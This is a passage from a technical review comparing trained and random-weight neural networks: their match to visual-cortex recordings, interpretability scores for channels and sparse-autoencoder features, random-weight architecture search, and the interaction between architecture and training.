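VGG-16 combines many design choices, so Farahat and Vinck built small networks with two or four convolutional layers and varied the nonlinearity and the type of pooling. They tested ReLU, two smoother functions (ELU and tanh), and no nonlinearity. They trained one version of each network directly on the recordings and left the filters of the other at random values.

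Farahat and Vinck gave each neuron 308 readout weights, one for each channel, row and column of the last layer, rather than one for each of its 173,056 features (256 channels at 26 × 26 positions). Such a readout can do little more than choose a region of the picture and mix the channels there, so the success of random filters with it does not come from a huge number of fitted weights.

The choice of nonlinearity mattered a great deal for V1 when the filters were random but hardly at all when they were trained, except that trained networks with no nonlinearity and average pooling did badly. The random ReLU networks scored 0.045 below their trained counterparts with average pooling and 0.068 below with max-pooling. In the later areas, these gaps were about 0.2. Max-pooling greatly improved the random networks that used other activation functions. It is itself nonlinear, so it can partly make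 up for a weak nonlinearity in the units.

Random filters come close to filters fitted to V1 recordings but do not equal them. The gaps of 0.045 and 0.068 are larger than the 0.009 gap for VGG-16 because the comparison is stricter. These trained filters learned from the V1 recordings themselves, whereas VGG-16 learned to classify objects.

#### Complexity

Farahat and Vinck propose that ReLU and max-pooling supply complexity, meaning how far the network's output departs from a straight line as its input changes. They measured it by moving the input along straight lines between random images and fitting each output, as a function of position x, with Chebyshev polynomials such as T₁(x) = x and T₃(x) = 4x³ − 3x. The complexity is the average order of these polynomials, weighted by their coefficients. An output proportional to x scores 1. An output of x³ equals ¾T₁ + ¼T₃ and scores ¾ · 1 + ¼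 · 3 = 1.5.

A quadratic function of complexity explained 81% to 86% of the variance in V1 scores across all the small networks, trained and untrained, but only 55% to 63% in the later areas. Random networks as complex as trained ones predicted V1 responses about as well, but IT responses much worse. Shuffling the trained weights and refitting the readout also lowered scores much more in the later areas than in V1.

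The evidence that complexity is the cause is weaker than these percentages make it look. Farahat and Vinck changed complexity only by changing the nonlinearity, the pooling or the training, each of which also changes other properties, such as how many units are silent for a given picture. Their measure also uses lines between random images that look like static, so it may not reflect how nonlinear a network is on photographs.

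#### Textures and digits

Farahat and Vinck filled handwritten digits with patches from ten textures and trained the same networks to name either the texture or the digit. Random ReLU networks were almost as good as trained ones at naming the texture but much worse at naming the digit. Complexity accounted for 95% of the variance in texture accuracy and 32% in digit accuracy. This fits He, Wang and Hopcroft's finding that sums over positions in a random network are enough to synthesise textures. Such sums leave out where the strokes lie, which is what defines a digit.

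Random networks fit the recordings in *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* poorly, even though V2, the next area after V1, responds to texture. The 103 random units that best matched the recordings had an error of 0.52, and an optimal weighting of all the random units lowered it only to 0.50. Both errors were larger than with trained weights. The poor fit can be reconciled with the result on ten textures if predicting V2 is the harder task. Ten textures can differ in their frequency content, which random filters pass on, whereas the V2 neurons' texture sensitivity is their extra response to natural textures over noise with the same frequencies.

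#### Orientation tuning

Most V1 neurons prefer a particular orientation. Regression doesn't test whether single network units do, because the readout mixes hundreds of channels. Farahat and Vinck therefore showed their small networks striped patches at different orientations and calculated each unit's circular variance,

CV = 1 − |Σ r_k · exp(2iθ_k)| / Σ r_k,

where r_k is the response to orientation θ_k. It is 0 for a unit that responds to one orientation only and 1 for a unit that responds equally to all. They then measured the distance between the distribution of these values in a network and the distribution in 339 macaque V1 neurons. A distance of 0 would mean identical distributions.

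Random ReLU networks were at a distance of about 0.2 from the neurons, and the other random networks were at 0.43 to 0.47. Random filters thus produce some orientation tuning, as the theorem about pooling units would suggest, although that theorem covers neither ReLU nor second layers. Training on the V1 recordings reduced the distance to between 0.06 and 0.08 for the ReLU networks, but only to between 0.25 and 0.30 for the tanh networks, even though both predicted V1 responses about equally well after training. Networks with nearly equal regression scores can therefore differ greatly in how their single units are tuned.

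### Two cases in which untrained networks came out ahead

Farahat's result suggests that untrained networks can at best do as well as trained ones, and only in V1. But two studies that used dissimilarity matrices, one of them in IT, found that untrained networks did better.

Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, compared networks with fMRI responses in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of 15 adults who had viewed 92 pictures. Training improved the match of a standard AlexNet in every layer but the first. They also tested a modified AlexNet with a different kind of normalisation and a fixed first step that removes colour and sharpens edges. The untrained version of this network matched IT better than the trained standard AlexNet did, and training it, with or without labels, made the match worse. No network reached the noise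 ceiling.

The edge-sharpening step is a hand-made feature detector, so some of the modified network's useful structure did not come from random filters. Truzzi and Cusack reply that, in earlier work by others, an edge detector alone matched IT much less well than AlexNet did, but the step could still help in combination with random layers. Training may also have worked poorly in this design, since the modified network trained with labels classified 35.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 56.6% for the standard one. The decline in its match to IT may therefore be specific to networks that learn less well. For the standard AlexNet, the result agrees with Farahat's.

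The other case is Leutenegger's small network, whose untrained version classified CIFAR-10 pictures at chance. Leutenegger compared its layers with fMRI responses of three people to 720 pictures of objects. The areas included the lateral occipital complex (LOC), an area involved in recognising objects. The scores are rank correlations, averaged over five random starting points for each kind of network:

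| Area | Untrained | Trained by backpropagation | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.076 | 0.034 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| V2 | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.05 to 0.09 |
| LOC | −0.005 | 0.012 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| IT | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.04 to 0.07 |

In V1, the untrained network scored higher than the trained one and than networks trained by three rules that are more biologically plausible, the best of which reached 0.064. Removing the influence of pixel similarity hardly changed the order. The order was the same in two of the three people, and the third person's data matched no network in any area.

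These correlations are tiny, since a rank correlation of 0.076 corresponds to about 0.6% of the variance in the ranks. The low noise ceiling explains part of this, but Leutenegger's statement that all conditions lie within or near the ceiling holds at best for V1 and V2. In LOC and IT, the best networks score less than half the ceiling's lower limit, so the similar scores in IT are weak evidence that training makes no difference there. The p-values in V1 and V2 are also too small, because the test shuffled 258,840 pairs as if they were independent, when they come from only 720 pictures.

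According to Leutenegger's text, only backpropagation reliably exceeds the untrained network for LOC, but in the results table the other three rules do too, each with a score of 0.006 and p < 0.001. Leutenegger also credits the preprint of Farahat and Vinck's chapter, under a shortened title, to Truzzi and Cusack.

Leutenegger trained the networks on 32 × 32 pixel pictures but compared them with the brain on 224 × 224 pixel pictures. This could have lowered the trained network's V1 score, because trained filters suit the small pictures, whereas random filters have no preferred scale. Leutenegger names this as a possible reason for the untrained network's advantage. The comparison also averaged each convolutional channel over all positions, which could have lowered all scores. V1 is a map of the visual field, so much of the difference between two pictures there depends on where the contrast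 lies, and averaging removes this information.

The amount of training may matter too. Leutenegger's network saw 8,000 pictures 40 times each, and these 320,000 presentations amount to about a quarter of one pass through ImageNet. Farahat and Vinck's V1 score was still well below its starting value after one full pass. If Leutenegger's network went through a similar decline, its training may have ended before the score recovered. This would explain why the untrained network had a clear advantage in Leutenegger's study but tied with the trained one in Farahat and Vinck's. It is only a conjecture, because the networks, pictures and measures differ.

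### Where untrained networks fall behind

In *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks*, Subramaniam and colleagues (2024) found no case in which an untrained network predicted brain activity as well as its trained counterpart. They recorded from electrodes inside the brains of seven children and young people with epilepsy as they watched feature films. They then used regression to predict the activity around each scene cut or spoken word from the features of 14 networks, which processed film frames, dialogue or both.

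At least one network predicted the signal at 498 of the 1,090 electrodes. At 120 of these, a trained network was counted as the best because no competitor had enough usable data. Subramaniam and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions at 278 others, and the trained version predicted the signal better at every one. They do not explain the remaining 100. The average gain in correlation was 0.107, which is large compared with the average score of 0.142 over all networks and electrodes.

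This does not contradict the V1 results. Only one of the networks, ConvNeXt, was convolutional. Most were transformers, for which Conwell and colleagues had found the largest gains from training. The electrodes also covered much of the brain, including regions that process language, where random filters on pictures should be of little use. The study does show that regression alone doesn't make untrained networks perform as well as trained ones.

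In *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*, Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan (2025) used rat behaviour as another test of the role of convolution. They gave VGG-16 the same pictures shown to rats that had learned to tell objects apart. They blurred the pictures and added noise to imitate a rat's poor eyesight, and shifted and tilted them to imitate its head movements. They then used a linear classifier on each layer to tell the objects apart, and compared its pattern of successes and errors with the rats'.

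When the objects changed in size or turned in depth, the untrained VGG-16 matched the rats as well as the trained one did, with a correlation of about 0.8, but the trained network did so in its middle layers and the untrained one only in its deepest convolutional layers. An untrained network of fully connected layers, with the same depth and number of weights, did not match the rats at any layer. Random weights were therefore enough to match the rats on changes in size and rotation in depth only when combined with convolution and pooling.

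The untrained VGG-16 did worse than rats on two harder tests. In the first, a mask hid most of the picture. Rats still recognised the objects, but the untrained network never reached their accuracy. The second test used random variants of a three-lobed object, each shown as a solid shape and as an outline. Rats classified the two versions alike about 70% of the time. The untrained network's consistency stayed close to chance in every layer, while the trained network matched the rats in its last layers.

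Muratore and colleagues also worked out which parts of the object each classifier relied on. Rats used the tips of the three lobes, whereas the untrained network used their bases, even where the pattern of errors agreed.

### Differences between species and between methods

When network features are fitted to neural responses by regression, how much training the network helps depends on the brain area in primates. In mice, Cadena and colleagues found no benefit from training in any of the four areas they studied. One possible reason is that the higher visual areas of mice are less specialised than primate IT. Conwell and colleagues found that features of intermediate complexity predicted all the mouse areas best, although the best features became somewhat more complex from V1 onwards. If no recorded mouse area corresponds to IT, we would not expect the large gaps between trained and untrained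 networks that Farahat and Vinck found in IT.

This does not mean that rodents see like untrained networks. Rats can cope with masks and outlines, which takes more than random convolution and pooling. When Conwell and colleagues compared dissimilarity matrices, trained networks matched the recordings better than untrained ones in every architecture. Neurons in mouse visual cortex may still be organised around differences that matter for recognition, even when a readout on random features predicts the responses of many individual neurons well.

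The choice of method doesn't account for all the disagreements either. Trained networks did better in mice when compared using dissimilarity matrices, but the two cases in which untrained networks did better in humans also used dissimilarity matrices. For convolutional networks in primates, the firmest result is that random filters predict V1 about as well as filters trained on object recognition and predict IT much less well. That result rests on regression alone. None of the primate studies applied both methods to the same neurons, as Conwell and colleagues did in mice, so it remains open whether random filters would still match trained ones in V1 in a comparison without fitted weights.

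## Interpretability scores for trained and untrained networks

Researchers can test whether people recognise what a network's channels respond to. If the pictures that most excite a channel all show dogs, people will readily name the pattern. Several groups have turned this idea into a score, using either human participants or a program to identify the patterns. Such a score is evidence of learning only if untrained networks score lower. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues established this kind of check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map marks the pixels that matter most for a network's answer. They argued that if a method's maps barely change when random weights replace the trained ones, the method can't be explaining what the network has learned.

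### People matching pictures

In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) tested how well people recognise the preferences of channels in an 11-layer network. Every layer applies nine fixed, hand-designed spatial filters to each channel (eight striped edge detectors at different orientations and one blur), then mixes the results with 1×1 weights. Only the mixing weights were random in the untrained version, so it had more useful structure than the fully random networks in most earlier experiments.

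Researchers passed a million ImageNet pictures through the network and looked at the 50 channels in the last layer whose responses varied most. For each channel, they took the 48 pictures with the highest responses and the 48 with the lowest, and split each set into two groups of 24. A participant saw one group as the target and chose which of two other groups matched it better. One of these two came from the same extreme as the target and the other from the opposite extreme, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

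| Mixing weights | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random in every layer | 35 | 68% |
| Learned without labels, last layer only | 33 | 60% |
| Learned without labels, every layer | 35 | 87% |
| Trained with labels on a million pictures | 38 | 96% |

The learning without labels used only 10,000 pictures. Passi and colleagues worked from the bottom layer up, setting each layer's mixing weights to the principal components of its filtered inputs, which are the combinations that vary most across natural pictures. This also improved the network's predictions of fMRI responses in high-level visual cortex. Learning in the last layer alone gave a lower score than no learning, so the gain depended on adapting the earlier layers too.

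If participants either recognised the common property or guessed, 68% correct means they recognised it in 36% of trials. The corresponding figures are 74% for learning without labels in every layer and 92% for full training. People can therefore still recognise a good deal with random mixing, though much less than after training.

The task doesn't measure what kind of property people recognised. The 48 pictures out of a million that activate a channel most are the top one in about 20,000. A channel that only tracked brightness would have nearly white pictures at one extreme and nearly black ones at the other. People would match these easily, so the channel could score as well as one that detects dogs.

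### From colour to category

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tested separately for simple and complex properties. They replaced the human participant with a program. Given the nine pictures that excite a channel most and two others, it chooses which of the two also excites the channel by picking the one with the closest match among the nine.

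The study used three definitions of similarity between pictures: a similar average colour, similarity on a perceptual measure built on a pre-trained network, and the same class label. The program's accuracy under each definition indicates what kind of property the channel responds to.

Klindt and colleagues applied this test to 256 channels in an early stage of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, and to an untrained version of the same network. Low-level properties such as colour predicted the untrained channels' preferences well, whereas class labels were better predictors for the trained ones. They show this shift in graphs, without numerical scores.

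Colour did so well partly because each channel's response was averaged over all positions in the picture. For a linear filter, this average depends only on the picture's average red, green and blue values, each weighted by the sum of the filter's weights for that colour, apart from effects at the borders. Rectification adds other influences, such as contrast, but a random filter will usually still follow average colour to some extent. This requires no learning, and people would probably find many of the resulting preferences easy to recognise.

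Klindt and colleagues checked the automated test's perceptual measure against human judgements of trained ImageNet networks. In the early layers of a ResNet50, agreement reached only 0.71 at most, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had no human judgements of untrained channels, so a direct comparison would require people to do the task with pictures that differ in content but not in colour.

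### Rotating a trained network's channels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) is an older method that compares each channel with labelled concepts. Its dataset combines several image collections and covers 1,197 concepts. Objects, parts and materials are outlined, textures and scenes have one label per image, and a program labelled the colour of every pixel.

For each channel, they find the response level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They then enlarge the map of those positions to the size of the picture and compare it with the labelled area of every concept. The score is the intersection over union,

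IoU = (area in both the channel's map and the concept) / (area in at least one of them),

summed over all pictures with labels of the relevant kind. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04. The measure for a whole layer is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

The threshold is well above chance. If a channel's strongest 0.5% of positions were unrelated to a concept, they would cover about 0.5% of the concept's area, so the IoU could not exceed about 0.005, whatever the concept's size. A channel can still pass by responding to something as simple as a color. If 5% of all pixels were blue and a channel's strongest responses all fell on blue, its IoU would be 0.005/0.05 = 0.1. Comparing a random network with a trained one therefore requires breaking down the total count by type of concept.

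Bau and colleagues tested whether single channels have a special status, using an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They multiplied the responses f(x) of its 256 Conv5 channels at each position by a random rotation matrix Q, which replaces each channel with a random mixture of all of them. This loses no information, because later layers can undo the rotation by multiplying by Q's transpose, but the rotated responses had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. A typical direction in the space of responses is thus much harder to interpret than a typical channel, which Bau and colleagues take as evidence that training aligns concepts with channels.

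Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the rotation ten times on each of two networks in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the work, and interpretability scores dropped clearly in both. They also retrained the top layers of a scene network on rotated and unrotated responses. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it, so the rotation barely reduced accuracy.

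For a layer with Gaussian random weights, we can predict the effect of a rotation without an experiment. Before rectification, the responses are Wx, where W holds the weights, and a rotation Q turns them into QWx. If the entries of W are independent Gaussian draws with the same spread, QW has the same distribution as W, so the rotated layer would have as many detectors on average as the original. Rectification acts on each channel separately, which sets the channels somewhat apart from other directions in activation space, but it does so in trained and untrained networks alike.

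Bau and colleagues list an AlexNet with random weights among the networks they tested, but they give no count of its detectors in the text. Indirect evidence comes from a scene network that they followed through training. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear in its Conv5 layer after about 10,000 training steps of 256 pictures each, roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training pictures. The task also affected which detectors appeared. A network trained to colour in greyscale pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour.

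### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Klindt and colleagues also grouped the responses of all 256 channels into clusters and used each cluster's centre as a direction in the space of responses. These directions were easier to interpret than single channels in both the trained and the untrained network. The clusters reflect how pictures are distributed in that space, and this distribution has structure even when the weights are random.

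Researchers who study language models use sparse autoencoders to search for interpretable directions on a much larger scale. The encoder computes one number for each feature from the model's activations and sets all but a few of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts until the sum is close to the original activations. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept that the model uses.

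Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual scores for such features depend on training. From Pythia, a family of language models, they picked several with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. A transformer of this kind reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the model as a fixed vector, its embedding, and each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Heap and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on the residual stream for five versions of each model:

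- the trained model;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a model with new Gaussian weights, including new embeddings, drawn with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of every token enters as a fresh random vector.

Each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens of text. It had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, and could use 32 of them at a time. For 100 features per autoencoder, a large language model read passages that activated the feature and wrote a description. To score the description, the same model received passages with marked tokens and judged whether the marked tokens were the ones that had activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly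 marked one, so guessing would score 0.5.

For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped in layer after layer, while the control stayed near chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of the trained and random versions with broadly similar accuracy. In small models the random versions scored lower, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The gap in small models agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that automatic scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

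The random versions whose weights had the same variance as the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the initial, untrained model did. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the weights in each layer matters. If so, a trained model differs from its own starting point partly because of the scale of its weights and partly because of what it learned. Shuffled weights are a useful second control in vision for the same reason.

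### Why structure in the input is enough

The control has trained weights, but its input represents a word differently each time it appears, and its score falls sharply. The random models have no learned weights, apart from embeddings in one version, but their input represents a given word the same way every time, and their scores stay high. The score thus depends more on regularities in the text than on how training changed the network.

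Those regularities survive multiplication by random weights. Heap and colleagues write the input as x = Dz plus noise, where z is a long list of numbers that are mostly zero and the columns of D are directions, one for each entry in z. A layer with weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z plus transformed noise.

The list z is unchanged, and only the directions have moved. An autoencoder trained on Wx can find the new directions just as it would have found the old ones.

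A random matrix with rows (0.4, −1.3) and (0.7, 0.5) maps three token embeddings, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), to (0.4, 0.7), (−1.33, 0.09) and (0.93, −0.79). The outputs still point in three different directions, so a feature that responds to one of them still responds to one token. ReLU without biases also preserves such directions when only one is active. Doubling an input doubles the output, so inputs along one line from the origin map to one line from the origin. When several directions are active, the output is no longer the sum of their separate outputs, and different lines can collapse onto each other, as the drift in the kernel theory would suggest. But the residual stream counteracts this by carrying the original embedding forward through every layer.

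The autoencoder is also large enough to have a separate feature for every token in the vocabulary. In the largest model that Heap and colleagues tested, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the autoencoder has 262,144 features, about five for each of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens. A feature that responds to a single token is easy to describe, and the description makes it easy to judge the marked passages.

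The examples in Heap and colleagues' paper show that such a feature may have little to do with meaning. In the largest model before training, one feature in the twelfth layer responded to the word "trainers", and its three strongest examples were about tennis coaches, training simulators and running shoes. In the trained model, a feature in the eighth layer responded to "Development" in three passages about economic development funds and authorities, and its description was about business and growth.

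To measure this difference, they calculated how widely each feature's activation is spread over tokens. If p_t is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t,

which is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and 3 for a feature that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Features with both a high entropy and a high interpretability score appeared only in the trained model. Entropy alone is not a measure of abstractness, because the control had the highest entropy and the worst descriptions.

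Random layers may add some structure of their own. Heap and colleagues passed two kinds of artificial data, one sparse by construction and the other Gaussian noise, through a small random network with one hidden layer. Before the network, the sparse data were much easier to rebuild from a few features. Afterwards the difference was small, because the network had made the noise easier to rebuild. Word vectors also became easier to rebuild. Heap and colleagues leave open whether this added structure or the structure already in the input matters more in transformers.

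### Measures that use labelled concepts

Other scores rely on concepts that people labelled beforehand. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied eight measures of this and other kinds to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Autoencoders with better reconstruction did not reliably do better on the practical measures. Automatic interpretability scores generally rose as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, but for most designs the larger autoencoders were worse at keeping related concepts in separate features.

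Not every measure makes sense for a random transformer. One measures how much worse the model predicts the next token when the autoencoder's output replaces its activations, but a random model predicts badly either way. Another, RAVEL, tests whether changing a few features can make a model place Paris in Japan while still naming French as the language spoken there. The test uses facts that the model gets right before the change, and a random model has no such facts.

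Sparse probing needs only a network's activations and labelled examples. For each labelled concept, a program picks the feature whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, and trains a simple classifier on it. The tasks include recognising a person's profession from a biography, the language of a document and the topic of a news story. Many of these labels can be predicted from single words. For example, a feature that responds only to "football" would help identify sports news, and a random transformer could contain such a feature. So even with human labels, a score may reflect the input text rather than anything the network learned in training.

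Concepts that no single token reveals are a harder test. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work by Karvonen and colleagues, in which autoencoders extracted meaningful structure much better from transformers trained on records of chess games than from random ones. They explain the difference by noting that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not appear in the input as a rare, separate item. It depends on where all the pieces stand, which a network has to work out from the record of moves.

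### Random autoencoders on trained models

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the autoencoder random and kept the language model trained, so their results concern what the autoencoder learns. They first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more frequent than others, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance in the data, but three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%.

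They then trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on the twelfth of 26 layers in the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three partly random versions. The frozen-decoder version keeps each feature's direction at its random starting value and trains the encoder, which determines when the feature is active. In the frozen-encoder version, random encoder weights and a learned threshold determine which inputs activate a feature. The soft-frozen version allows a feature's direction to change during training, as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at or above 0.8.

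Their headline figures pair the fully trained autoencoder with a strong baseline on each measure. Interpretability is 0.87 for the baseline and 0.90 for full training, sparse probing 0.69 and 0.72, and editing facts with RAVEL 0.73 and 0.72. But different baselines supply these figures, and no single one keeps up on every measure, as the averages over three runs show for one design:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Editing facts |
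|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Soft-frozen features can learn a good deal, because the rule only requires each one to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. If r is that direction and f is any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1, the rule allows 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature has practically no chance of getting within a cosine of 0.8 of a given concept. That is true, but the feature can move a long way towards the concept without getting that close. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31 with f. At that limit,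 the probing score fell to 0.637 and the editing score to 0.681.

These scores also have to be compared with each measure's floor. The editing score averages two parts, whether the targeted fact changes and whether the other facts stay the same. An intervention that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave all the facts unchanged. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is barely above that. In the nineteenth layer even the fully trained autoencoder scored only 0.512, so the frozen versions had little room to score lower. The floor for sparse probing is higher than its chance level of 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 in the twelfth layer by probing the model's raw activations without an autoencoder. If the two set-ups are comparable, the frozen encoder's 0.638 is no better than using no autoencoder. In the nineteenth layer, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.806 on probing and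 the best frozen version 0.758.

Across two language models and several designs, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 of them and at editing in 20. With only three runs per version, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

The frozen encoder is the closest counterpart to random units in an untrained vision network. About 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7 (guessing gives 0.5). Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will match a recognisable pattern by chance, just as some random units in AlexNet respond to faces. But unlike units in an untrained network, these directions are applied to the activations of a trained model, which may already have arranged its inputs by meaning.

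Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained autoencoders with fully random ones on CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, by inspecting the ImageNet pictures that activated rarely used features. Some trained features in the third and ninth layers showed clearer concepts, but many in the fifth and seventh were hard to name. The researchers did not ask people to rate these features, so they have no score to compare with the 68% that Passi and colleagues measured for an untrained network.

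## What a random baseline can and cannot show

Researchers usually publish a new learning algorithm together with an architecture, so a good algorithm in a poor architecture can score lower than a poor algorithm in a good one. Saxe and colleagues therefore suggested also reporting the same architecture's score with random weights, to separate its contribution from the algorithm's. They also suggested searching for architectures by scoring many candidates with random weights and training only the best few. This second proposal is easier to check, because researchers can train the candidates and see whether the ranking holds.

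### Searching for architectures without training them

In 2011, most of the time needed to test an architecture went into learning the filters. For a representative design on greyscale CIFAR-10, learning them without labels took 26.1 hours, fine-tuning took one hour, and training the classifier took another. With random filters, only the classifier has to be trained, so the test is 28 times faster. On the reduced NORB set, the time fell from 3.6 hours to 0.1, a factor of 36.

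Choosing network designs by their untrained scores is useful only if the designs that score well untrained also tend to score well after training. Among the 11 designs that Saxe and colleagues tested, the three with the highest untrained scores included the best trained network on both image sets. Three designs picked blindly would include the best one 27% of the time, so this result is encouraging but not strong evidence.

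They then tried a harder case, a network with two convolution-and-pooling stages on CIFAR-10. They searched the first stage's settings using random weights, trained the top candidates and compared them on held-out images. Accuracy rose from 70.6% with hand-chosen settings to 73.1%. The random networks were far less accurate than the trained ones, but their accuracies only have to put the settings in the right order to guide a search. The experiment doesn't show how much this ranking helped, because training several candidates and keeping the best would improve on a single hand-chosen design even if the candidates were picked at random.

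Saxe and colleagues advised averaging over several random draws. They also warned that they did not know whether the correlation would persist in deeper networks with other nonlinearities.

In *Accelerating Multi-Objective Neural Architecture Search by Random-Weight Evaluation*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2021) trained only the classification layer of modern convolutional networks, leaving all other layers frozen at random values. They scored each design by its error rate, which took about ten seconds per design, and compared the scores with those from NAS-Bench-301, a statistical model that predicts the trained accuracy of any design in a large family. By the end of the search, the random-weight score ranked designs about as well as ten epochs (passes through the data) of training did. The correlation between random-weight and trained performance therefore extends beyond shallow networks.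 But Hu and colleagues scored smaller copies with five layers and later trained versions with 20, so they did not score the deep random networks whose accuracy falls to near chance.

Their score also beat four zero-cost proxies, which are numbers computed from one or a few passes through an untrained network, with no readout. One of these, Synflow, is close to a count of the weights. They did not compare their score with the count itself, which is harder to beat. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked designs from the same family and found that the number of weights had a rank correlation of 0.508 with predicted accuracy, against 0.193 for Synflow.

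#### The number of weights as a competitor

Yang and colleagues compared 19 existing scores on four collections of networks whose trained accuracies are known. In three collections the designs differ in their wiring, and in the fourth only in the widths of their layers. The table gives the rank correlation between some of the scores and trained accuracy:

| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS-Bench-101 | NATS-Bench, widths only |
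|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.724 | 0.397 | 0.510 | 0.824 |
| NASWOT (which ReLU units switch on for which images) | 0.759 | 0.309 | 0.469 | 0.488 |
| ZiCo (how much gradients vary) | 0.790 | 0.621 | 0.568 | 0.841 |
| AZ-NAS (four measures combined) | 0.897 | 0.676 | 0.608 | 0.756 |
| Yang and colleagues, five measures combined | 0.927 | 0.664 | 0.750 | 0.747 |
| The same with about 1% of full training | 0.946 | 0.715 | 0.786 | 0.894 |

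Yang and colleagues conclude that no single proxy robustly beats the number of weights everywhere. In their figures, ZiCo does beat the number of weights in all four columns, but by only 0.017 in the last. Even the combined score does worse than the number of weights when only the widths vary.

Other recent work also finds these scores fragile. According to *FENAS* (2026), they depend on the data set and search space because each proxy captures a single local property of a network. Combining proxies helps only if they measure different things, and *ZAPS* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.996 on NAS-Bench-201 between two of them, the number of weights and the number of arithmetic operations. *Training-free Neural Architecture Search for RNNs and Transformers* (2023) reports that an early proxy became less reliable on ImageNet and among the most accurate designs, which a search has to tell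 apart.

The last row of the table is the most informative. Yang and colleagues trained about 6% of the designs for about 15% of the usual time and used the early learning curves to correct the ranking of all the others. In the widths-only collection, this raised the correlation from 0.747 to 0.894. On a collection of recurrent language models, the best initial score reached a correlation of only 0.31, while the loss after eight epochs reached about 0.92. How a network learns also depends on its design, and scores computed before training mostly don't capture this.

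### Why architecture and learning do not add up

Suppose an untrained network scores 50 and its trained copy 70. It is tempting to say that the architecture gives 50 points and learning adds 20. Adding a second architecture, with equally invented scores, shows what is wrong with this:

| | Untrained | Trained | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Architecture B | 40 | 80 | 40 |

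Replacing A with B lowers the score by 10 points when the networks are untrained (first column) but raises it by 10 when they are trained (second column). The gain from training is therefore 20 points larger for B than for A.

We can divide the 30-point difference between the untrained A and the trained B in two ways. If we change the architecture first and then train, the architecture contributes −10 points and learning +40. If we train first and then change the architecture, learning contributes +20 and the architecture +10. The scores give no reason to prefer either order.

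The same analysis of variance that researchers use on number units makes the difficulty explicit. Write each score as

score = μ + (effect of architecture) + (effect of training) + (interaction).

Here μ is the overall average, 60. Training moves a score 15 points up or down from it. Both architectures average 60, so the main effect of architecture is zero, and the interaction is 5 points up or down. Reporting only the two main effects would imply that the choice of architecture is irrelevant, although it changes the score by 10 points in both trained and random networks.

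The decomposition "architecture gives X, learning adds Y" is valid only if architecture and training don't interact, meaning that training adds the same amount to every architecture. Architecture search requires only that the best untrained network is also the best after training. If B rose from 40 to 65 instead of 80, training would still add different amounts to the two networks, but the better untrained network would also be the better trained one.

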